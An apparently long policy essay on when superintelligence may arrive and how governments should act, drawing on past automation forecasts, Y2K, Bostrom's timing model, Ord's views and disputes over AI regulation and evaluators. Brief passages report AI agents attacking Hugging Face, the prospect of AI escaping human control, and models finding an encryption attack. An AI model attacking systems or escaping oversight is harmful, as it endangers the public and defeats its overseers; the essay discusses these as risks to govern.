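In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress rejected the idea that machines were about to make paid work obsolete, concluding that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 2% a year before 1947 and by 3.2% a year since, which was a substantial increase but not a revolution.

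Its reasoning was mostly arithmetic. To keep unemployment from rising, output has to grow as fast as productivity and the labour force combined, less any fall in working hours. The commission expected the labour force to grow by 1.9% a year. If productivity rose by 2.8% and hours fell by 0.3%, output would have to grow by

2.8 + 1.9 − 0.3 = 4.4% a year.

That was demanding but possible, because output had been growing by slightly more than 4.5% a year since 1960. The commission thought that technology largely determined which people lost their jobs, while total demand determined how many were out of work and for how long.

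This finding is narrower than the slogan suggests. If productivity grew by 20% a year, demand would have to grow even faster, and the report does not show that it could. The commission said only that it saw no sign of such an acceleration in the next ten years.

Although it rejected the memorandum's forecast, the commission also recommended an income floor for families and public jobs for people who couldn't find other work. Its reason was poverty. Nearly 35 million Americans were poor in 1963, and about half of them lived in families whose breadwinner worked full time.

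The economist Milton Friedman, who didn't believe work would end, had other reasons for popularising a negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a threshold. The government ran experiments with it from 1968, and President Richard Nixon proposed a related plan that Congress didn't pass. In 1975 Congress created the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low wages. That measure has lasted, but it pays only people who work, whereas the memorandum had called for separating income from work.

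### Forty-seven per cent

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that about 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They calculated it like this:

1. Together with other researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not.
2. They used a government database to score occupations on skills that machines found difficult, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion.
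3. A statistical model learned from the 70 examples how the skills related to the labels, and then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
4. They counted everyone in an occupation with a probability above 70% as being at high risk.

The 47% is therefore the share of people working in occupations above a cutoff, not a forecast that 47% of jobs will disappear. It depends heavily on the first step, which *Behind the headline number* criticises as subjective.

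In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks individual workers said they did, and estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only about a quarter of those clerks did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact.

The lower figure also depends on the cutoff. Suppose an occupation has a 75% probability of automation and the cutoff is 70%, so all its workers count as high risk. If a closer look shows that the probabilities for individual jobs are spread evenly from 50% to 100%, the average is still 75%, but the share of workers counted as high risk falls from 100% to 60%.

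*Behind the headline number* also compared the 2013 scores with changes in employment up to 2018. The scores predicted those changes no better than an older method based only on how routine a job is. Five years is a short test of a forecast for ten or 20, but Frey and Osborne's view of what is hard for machines has proved only partly right. They wrote that legal writing and truck driving would "soon be automated", while persuading would not. Language models can now draft legal documents, and in experiments they can change people's minds, but people still drive nearly all trucks.

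### Andrew Yang's truck drivers

The threat of automation to truck drivers was central to the campaign of Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who sought the Democratic nomination for president in 2020. He proposed a "Freedom Dividend" of $1,000 a month for every American adult, partly funded by a 10% value-added tax. His spokesman told FreightWaves that the threat to truckers was a key part of the case for it. Yang told ThinkProgress that there might be "five to 10 years before the truck drivers get sent home", and he thought self-driving vehicles alone could cause riots, according to Axios' *Andrew Yang promises to protect American trucking industry from automation* (2019).

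Yang's proposal was far larger than the loss of truck-driving jobs could justify. Paying $12,000 a year to 250 million adults would have cost $3 trillion a year. The country's 3.5 million truck drivers would have received $42 billion, or 1.4% of that. Paying each of them $50,000 a year to stay at home would have cost $175 billion. Yang's argument therefore depended on automation also replacing shop assistants, call-centre staff and accountants, as he predicted it would.

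Yang left the race in February 2020. The ten years in his forecast are not quite over. Driverless trucks have since begun to carry freight on a few routes, but there have been no mass layoffs of drivers. Weeks after he dropped out, the pandemic, rather than automation, made cash payments to nearly everyone politically possible, and Congress voted to send most adults up to $1,200 each.

Yang also made an argument for a basic income that didn't depend on when automation would arrive. WBUR (2019) reported that he cited Thomas Paine, who in the 1790s proposed paying young adults out of a tax on inheritances as a matter of justice. In Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (2018), he also called the money a dividend for the people as owners of the country. OpenAI appeals to a similar idea in proposing a wealth fund. Someone who finds this persuasive can support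 a basic income however long truckers keep their jobs, but Yang based his campaign largely on a forecast of job losses, which events could refute.

### The year 2000

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, had a known date, but it was unclear how much damage it would do. Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s had stored years as two digits because memory was expensive. A computer that read "00" as 1900 might calculate that someone born in 1950 was minus 50 years old. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired a special committee on the problem, as saying in June 1998 that he didn't know whether it would be a "bump in the road" or cause a worldwide recession.

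The United States spent about $100 billion on repairs and preparations, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. When 2000 came, some Medicare payments were late, some emergency phone lines had trouble and a spy satellite system worked less well for a while, but nothing serious happened. The committee judged the spending necessary, but it wasn't impartial, since it had spent almost two years urging people to prepare.

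The committee's own report contains two pieces of evidence for the sceptics. Countries that started late also had few failures, which surprised the committee. In late 1998, experts expected 2–3% of the chips built into machinery to fail, but tests a year later suggested that only 0.001% would, or ten in a million.

The committee's explanations were that late starters could copy repairs others had already worked out, that many of them turned their clocks back as a stopgap, and that extra staff stood by to run things by hand. Some countries also hid their problems. Bennett said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about them, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

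So the threat was real, but some of the money was probably wasted, though it is hard to say how much. If a disaster would have cost $1 trillion, the $100 billion was worth spending only if it reduced the chance of one by at least ten percentage points, and nobody knows how likely a disaster was without the repairs. Some of the benefits didn't depend on whether the repairs prevented a disaster, because organisations had replaced old systems, learned which ones they relied on and tested their emergency plans.

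Y2K is an encouraging precedent for acting on a warning, but the problem was unusually easy to address. Engineers knew the deadline and how to fix the fault, and they could set a computer's clock forward to see what broke, which nobody can do with superintelligence.

### Measures that outlived their forecasts

Measures tended to last when people had reasons to want them besides the forecast. Income support appealed to people who worried about poverty or wanted simpler welfare, and better computer systems were useful whether or not the year 2000 date change caused failures. Energy tokens had no such additional supporters. But other reasons didn't guarantee success, since there were several for a universal basic income and Congress never passed one.

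A mistaken forecast can also do some good. Without the automation scare, Congress would probably not have passed the law creating the commission, which drew attention to poverty among people with full-time jobs. But when a forecast fails, it can discredit whatever its supporters have attached to it. These famous cases may not be representative, because dramatic failures are more likely to become famous than modest forecasts that led to a sensible retraining scheme.

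### Why AI might be different

People who expect superintelligence soon can reply that the earlier forecasts concerned much narrower machines. A tractor could replace a farmworker, but it couldn't do the job he then found in the city. New work went to people because only people could do it. AI that can do research could presumably learn many of the new jobs too, perhaps before the displaced workers did. The commission's slogan might then be true without being any comfort to workers, because the work would still exist but machines would do it.

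This is a strong reply, and the commission's report, which looked only ten years ahead, doesn't rule it out. But "The Triple Revolution" also said that the machines of its time were different in kind, and it was wrong about what would follow. The evidence is much better today, since AI already does some of the research used to build its successors, which no computer could do in 1964.

The old failures are therefore weak evidence about what AI will be able to do, but better evidence about how long a new ability takes to change employment, because that also depends on employers, customers and laws. Frey and Osborne note that Google announced in October 2010 that it had made several Toyota Priuses fully autonomous. Part of the delay since then was technical, because those cars could not yet go everywhere without a driver. But even after driverless trucks work on one route, somebody has to buy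 them, insure them and get permission to run them on the next.

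## Whether policy should rest on an early date

Governments have to decide what to fund, forbid and build without knowing when superintelligence will arrive, or whether it will. Some people want them to assume an early date, while others think that assumption does harm before anyone can check whether it is right.

### The case for acting now

Laws take years to draft, pass and apply. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, more than five years later. Treaties can take longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency, Altman's model for a global AI body, opened in 1957, twelve years after the first nuclear explosions, and the treaty behind most of its inspections came into force only in 1970. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, a government that starts drafting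 a law then might have it in effect in 2032.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws in the eleven weeks since Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Eleven weeks is a short time for a legislature, especially with an election in the middle, but METR's whole study of Anthropic took about as long.

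People also need time to invent ways of checking an agreement. In a podcast interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord gave an example from the nuclear arms race. To prove that it had scrapped its bombers, a superpower could saw them in half and leave the pieces in the open for the other side's spy planes to photograph. Ord thinks nobody comes up with an idea like that in the first week, and that many people who call an AI treaty unverifiable have thought about it for less than a day.

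Some harms can't be undone. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it, even if someone discovers a month later that it can help to design a pathogen. The most convincing proof that an AI system can escape human control would be for one to do so. OpenAI's agents did little damage when they attacked Hugging Face, but a more capable swarm might not leave time for a second warning. Warning signs may also become harder to interpret. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits of leading AI developers, told the Associated Press that oversight gets more difficult as models grow more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they do what they do.

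Acting early has its own risks, as even Amodei accepts. Some people were already calling for a pause in 2023, but he likens safety research on that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht extends this objection to detailed laws about superintelligence. Leicht argues that nobody can write them well until human-level AI is in wide use, because only then will voters care enough and experts see far enough ahead. Until then, Leicht thinks governments should prepare for disruption in the labour market, share access to AI between countries, and hire people who understand the technology.

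Leicht's advice about institutions is sensible on any forecast. Leicht's case for waiting is weaker, because it depends on years passing between human-level AI and superintelligence, and it excludes a rapid intelligence explosion. November's exit poll also showed that voters have started to care about AI sooner than Leicht expected, although it can't yet do most of their jobs.

### What critics say an early date does to policy

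In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) accused policymakers of listening to AI companies instead of researchers. Salvaggio's main evidence was the AAAI survey's finding about current methods, which doesn't show when researchers expected AGI. Another result from the survey supports the accusation better. About 77% of respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. This is a view about what to aim for, so AGI arriving next year wouldn't refute it.

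Salvaggio also warns of "generality debt", which builds up when governments put off difficult decisions in the hope that AGI will make them easy. A country might burn more gas to power data centres because it expects AGI to solve climate change. If AGI is late, the country will have raised its emissions and still have no solution. The plan is doubtful even if AGI is early, since people would still have to license and build any fusion reactor an AI designed.

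AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, makes a more philosophical case. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object that superintelligence is first called possible and then treated as certain, so that it limits every other choice. They argue that it should be treated as one outcome that a society may promote or avoid. Otherwise, governments ask how to make superintelligence safe once it comes instead of asking what kinds of AI people want.

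This criticism applies to executives who call powerful AI inevitable and to plans that simply adapt to it, but not to Sanders and Casar, who want to ban superintelligence because they think people can still prevent it. Someone can believe that superintelligence will arrive in 2029 unless governments act, just as an engineer can predict that a bridge will collapse unless somebody repairs it.

AlgorithmWatch objects, second, to false precision. A probability for AGI is somebody's opinion, without the many trials that support a probability for a coin toss. Multiplying that opinion by a huge number can make every present concern look trivial. Suppose a measure reduces the risk of human extinction by one in a million. Counting only the 8 billion people alive, it saves 8,000 lives on average. Counting also ten quadrillion people who might live in the future, it saves 10 billion, more than everyone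 on Earth, and so outweighs any hospital or civil right.

That is a good reason to distrust calculations that use astronomical numbers. But the case for precaution doesn't depend on them, since a 1% chance of killing everyone now alive means 80 million deaths on average. And no one can avoid guessing at probabilities. Loi and colleagues argue that human rights abuses could erode democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against threats to their existence, and they call this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI. That comparison is also a probability judgement, but it gives no number that others could dispute.

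### Who gains from the forecast

The essay *AGI Hype*, posted on the forum LessWrong, sets out AI companies' incentives in four cases, depending on whether AGI arrives and whether policy targets it. If AGI arrives, nobody can say what will happen to the companies under either policy. If it doesn't, rules for ordinary AI would limit their power, while rules for AGI would let them sell ordinary AI with few restrictions. So a company that cares only about profit should want politicians to worry about AGI. According to an opinion piece in ITWeb, such worry could distract from insecure products, surveillance, concentrated power, and data centres' use of water and electricity.

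A reader of *AGI Hype* replied that bad motives don't make a prediction false, and that policies chosen for a world without AGI could be a serious mistake if AGI is near. The reader also thought that most current harms work much like the feared ones, only less intensely, so rules against current harms may help with the feared ones too. That seems right for agents that break into computers, but less so for copyright.

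The companies' behaviour has also changed. On 12 September the four biggest labs took nine hours to endorse slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). VandeHei and Allen report that on 30 November Amodei and Altman each proposed limits on their own industry. That week Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said there was "no path forward without regulation".

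Anthropic has also made some sacrifices. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, and has transferred dozens of technical staff to work such as safety, with more than 100 to follow, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also testing a rule that keeps a new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days after training. These steps are hard to explain as a distraction from regulation, but they are small and Anthropic can reverse them at any time.

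David Sacks, by contrast, concludes from the same requests that the companies want regulation because it will hurt their competitors. In a September post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that if the two leading companies are frightened by their own models, they don't need anyone's permission to stop. In November he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large labs can absorb the fixed cost of compliance and small ones can't.

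Anthropic's delay supports the first part of this, since no law required it. But a company can slow down alone only while its lead lasts. Another column, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. A lab that paused for the "extra year or two" Amodei wants would be overtaken long before the pause ended, perhaps by a less careful company.

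The argument about fixed costs depends on which developers the law covers. A $20 million audit would take a fifth of a start-up's $100 million budget but only 0.2% of a $10 billion budget. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* explains that the FRONTIER Act would require continuous outside verification only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. This would exempt start-ups, but also small firms with dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and alter.

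The second Townhall column also complained that Amodei's September essay left out product liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits because it grows with the harm a product does. Amodei answered this in his November principles. According to Mynavi News, they would keep companies liable for careless harm even if they had followed every AI rule, and would let states regulate more strictly than Congress in many areas. Anthropic's draft bill of October would have overridden some state laws, so the legislation the company supports in 2027 will be better evidence of its motives than either essay.

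Sacks and *AGI Hype* could both be right. A company might welcome expensive rules about superintelligence, which burden its rivals, and resist rules about surveillance, which burden its own products. Neither charge is evidence about when superintelligence will arrive.

Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, worries more about what governments give up for the technology than about rules. By the time a forecast fails, governments may have put money into a dirty electricity grid instead of clean power, cut education in favour of chatbots, weakened the safety net and helped a few people become much richer. Donovan suspects that some supporters want these changes anyway, and that appeals to national security help them avoid debate.

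This is a serious objection to racing, because all these losses come from trying to build superintelligence faster. It has less force against caution, since inspecting laboratories doesn't require closing schools. But caution can concentrate power in other ways. If a pause exempts military projects, AI research may move to where the public can see least of it.

### How much a warning is worth

People often argue as if the right policy followed from the date. A simple calculation shows what else it depends on. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence arrives early, say by 2030. An irreversible measure, such as dismantling an industry, averts a loss of 20 if arrival is early and costs 10 if it is late. Its average benefit is

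20*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 10,

which is positive when *p* is above 1/3.

Now suppose that a government can prepare the measure at a cost of 1 and use it only if warning signs appear. If the signs catch 70% of early arrivals, the average benefit is

0.7 × 20*p* − 1 = 14*p* − 1.

Preparing is better than acting irreversibly when *p* is below about 0.56. If the signs reveal only 30% of early arrivals, the benefit of preparing is 6*p* − 1, and it is the better choice only when *p* is below about 0.38.

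| Chance of early arrival | Act irreversibly now | Prepare; signs catch 70% | Prepare; signs catch 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −7 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 30% | −1 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 45% | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 8 | 7.4 | 2.6 |

The choice of policy depends as much on whether there will be a warning as on the date, though people argue far more about dates. Someone who puts the chance of an early date at 10% and someone who puts it at 45% should both prepare if they trust the warning signs, while two people who agree on 45% should choose differently if only one of them expects a warning.

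False alarms make waiting for signs less attractive. If the signs also appear in 20% of cases where arrival is late, and the government then loses the 10 for no benefit, preparing with good signs is best only if *p* is below 0.5. With signs that appear in just 30% of early arrivals, preparing is never the best choice, and the government should do nothing if *p* is below 1/3 and act irreversibly if it is above.

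The numbers are invented, and the result also depends on the size of the loss. If early arrival would cause a loss of 200 instead of 20, the irreversible measure is the better choice once the chance of early arrival exceeds about 5%. This is why people who expect extinction favour drastic measures even when they are unsure of the date. The calculation also assumes that a warning comes early enough to use. A government that needs five years to pass a law cannot act on a sign that appears three months ahead, so it would have to pass the law before the sign appears.

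### Bostrom's risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom tries to work out the best time to build superintelligence. He compares building it to a dangerous operation that a patient with a fatal illness is considering, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He takes people to have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everybody, it lengthens the average life when

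(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever *x* is below about 97%. The conclusion is startling, and it comes almost entirely from the 1,400. If success meant 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

The next model lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. The best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model says to launch at once. For an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives:

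| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The delay is longest when safety work is moderately slow. It is shorter when the work is very fast, because the work is soon finished, and when the work hardly helps, because people die during the wait for little benefit.

Bostrom then generally advises developing AGI quickly and pausing once it exists, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them. In most of his cases, the best pause comes at that point and lasts for months or a few years.

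The model counts only people alive today. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that if future generations count, very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. The model also combines everyone's interests as though they belonged to one patient. A patient can consent to surgery, but here a few companies or governments would impose the risk on everybody, including children who could safely wait. Bostrom accepts that interests differ, and that the old, the ill and the poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable. He also tests the effect of people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, which lengthens the delays without changing the general result.

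The advice to hurry is weaker than the advice to pause late. It relies on an enormous gain in lifespan and on someone being able to pause development once superintelligence is close. A lab with a lead of a few months can't pause for a few years. The advice to pause late holds under a much wider range of assumptions, because people learn more from a dangerous system than from its weaker predecessors, which was also Amodei's point about bacteria. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

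In a final version of the model, nobody knows how risky the system is, and researchers test it repeatedly. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes its first test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% chance passes 90% of the time. Researchers can therefore use the tests to identify terrible systems, but can hardly distinguish a bad one from a slightly better one. Even so, the best plan is now to launch when the tests go well and keep waiting when they don't, rather than set a date.

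### Planning for 2028 and 2038

On 2 July 2026, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that is capable of taking over the world and that makes science and technology advance at least twice as fast as before. His estimate may have changed since, because he gave it before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem and before METR's report on Anthropic. Even then, he couldn't rule out transformative AI arriving within nine months.

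Ord thinks the best short answer to when AI will arrive is "We don't know". He worries that a minister would hear this as permission to choose whichever date is convenient. He compares the situation to that of a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, which would take too long to help if the eruption came within a year but could save the town if it came later.

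The debate about early dates tends to overlook measures that are worthwhile only if there is enough time for them to work. Ord's example is a European alternative to American AI. With two years left, there would be no point in starting one, but with ten, it could be the most important project of all. He wants different people to specialise in different arrival dates, and thinks governments give too little attention to early arrival while many of his colleagues are too sure of it.

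Ord's view of employment also implies two separate deadlines for policy. He compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but not ready to run Apple. Depending on the job, it might need between six months and 20 years to reach a senior standard. If so, a government could need inspectors in 2028 but not need support for mass unemployment until the 2030s.

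Despite his late median forecast, Ord wants a moratorium on superintelligence. He prefers it to a pause because development resumes automatically when a pause ends, whereas a moratorium lasts until society finds a good reason to lift it. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2038 can therefore want stricter limits than Amodei, who expects powerful AI much sooner.

### Measures for an unknown date

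Many measures don't require anyone to settle the date first.

| Measure | If arrival is early | If arrival is late |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of models | May catch a dangerous system before its release | Catches ordinary faults |
| Incident reporting | Gives others time to fix the same weakness | Works like accident reports in aviation |
| Income insurance | Supports people whose jobs AI takes | Supports people who lose jobs in a recession |
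| Emergency plan to halt automated AI research | Could prevent a loss of control | Is little use but costs little |
| Crash programme that moves most AI researchers to safety | Could solve urgent problems in time | Delays useful products |
| Ending training for professions that AI may replace | Spares students some wasted years | Causes shortages that last for years |
| Replacing civil servants before the systems work | Saves a little money slightly sooner | Breaks public services |

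Outside testing, incident reporting and income insurance are the easiest measures to defend. Incident investigations already work for ordinary software. In 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft could have prevented a 2023 breach of its cloud email service, and the company promised to put security ahead of new features. People could learn from that investigation without agreeing about superintelligence. But such bodies need protection. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating another large attack.

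The emergency plan and the crash programme are both much more useful if arrival is early. The plan is still worth having if a government thinks early arrival unlikely, just as offices hold fire drills even though a fire is unlikely. The crash programme requires more confidence in an early date because it takes people away from other work.

Ending professional training is the clearest mistake to avoid. A radiologist in the United States trains for about nine years after a first degree. If medical schools and hospitals stopped admitting newcomers to this training from 2027 to 2031 and then reopened it, no new radiologists would qualify from 2036 to 2040, and extra spending in 2036 could not make them qualify sooner. If training continued and AI did replace radiologists in 2030, some students would have lost a few years. That would be unfortunate, but much less harmful than a hospital having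 nobody to read its scans.

Civil servants are similarly hard to replace. Suppose a tax office dismisses 1,000 inspectors because it expects software to do their work soon, and the software turns out to do 80% of it. The office now needs 200 inspectors, but the best of those it dismissed have found other jobs. It could have avoided this by running the software alongside the inspectors for a year. If the software had been as good as promised, the office would have lost only a year's wages.

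A long halt to AI development can also do harm if it comes too early, and Bostrom lists several ways. People may decide that it was pointless and refuse another when they need one. Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI leaps ahead when the halt ends. Or a temporary measure may become permanent and deny people the benefits. Nobody has measured these possibilities, and Ord thinks the opposite could happen in some cases, since a long moratorium might discourage investors and become easier to keep.

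### Who judges the warning signs

A plan that waits for warnings needs somebody to notice them, and the companies usually see them first. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers, who learned of it from Anthropic, were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. The company also decided what METR could publish about the pace of its research, and removed much of the evidence.

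The White House accord does little to change this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to develop the standards among themselves. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump said he was considering a ten-member AI safety committee, but didn't say who would sit on it or what it could do.

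Evaluators inside the companies would see more. Amodei suggests METR for the role, but Sacks objects that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR's public criticism of Anthropic counts against this objection, but finding independent evaluators is still a general problem, because few people understand these systems, and many of them know people at the labs, have worked there or would like to. Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit-rating agencies depended on fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and they gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. A regulator could reduce this danger by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on all the labs.

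Congress is considering two arrangements. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license private verifiers, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would check every year whether there were enough of them and whether they were independent. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants a government agency to review the most advanced models itself. An agency would have more authority than private verifiers and would not need to please customers, but it would answer to a president who has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax and might not want to hear a warning.

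Neither arrangement will work if people wait until a warning has appeared to argue about what counts as one. METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but this triggered no automatic response. A law could set the consequence in advance. For example, if evaluators found that AI was leading more than half of a lab's research, the lab would have to wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next. The lab would then have a reason to define "leading" narrowly, so the evaluators would need to control the definition as well as the measurement.

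The law must also say who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to convince a judge that a model is dangerous, using evidence held mostly by the company. Altman and Brockman's proposal would require the company to show that its safeguards work before it goes further. Under the second rule, a company that hides its evidence only delays itself, so it has a reason to let outsiders examine that evidence. The rule will also delay some harmless models, and how much that matters depends on how many there are and how long the evaluators take.
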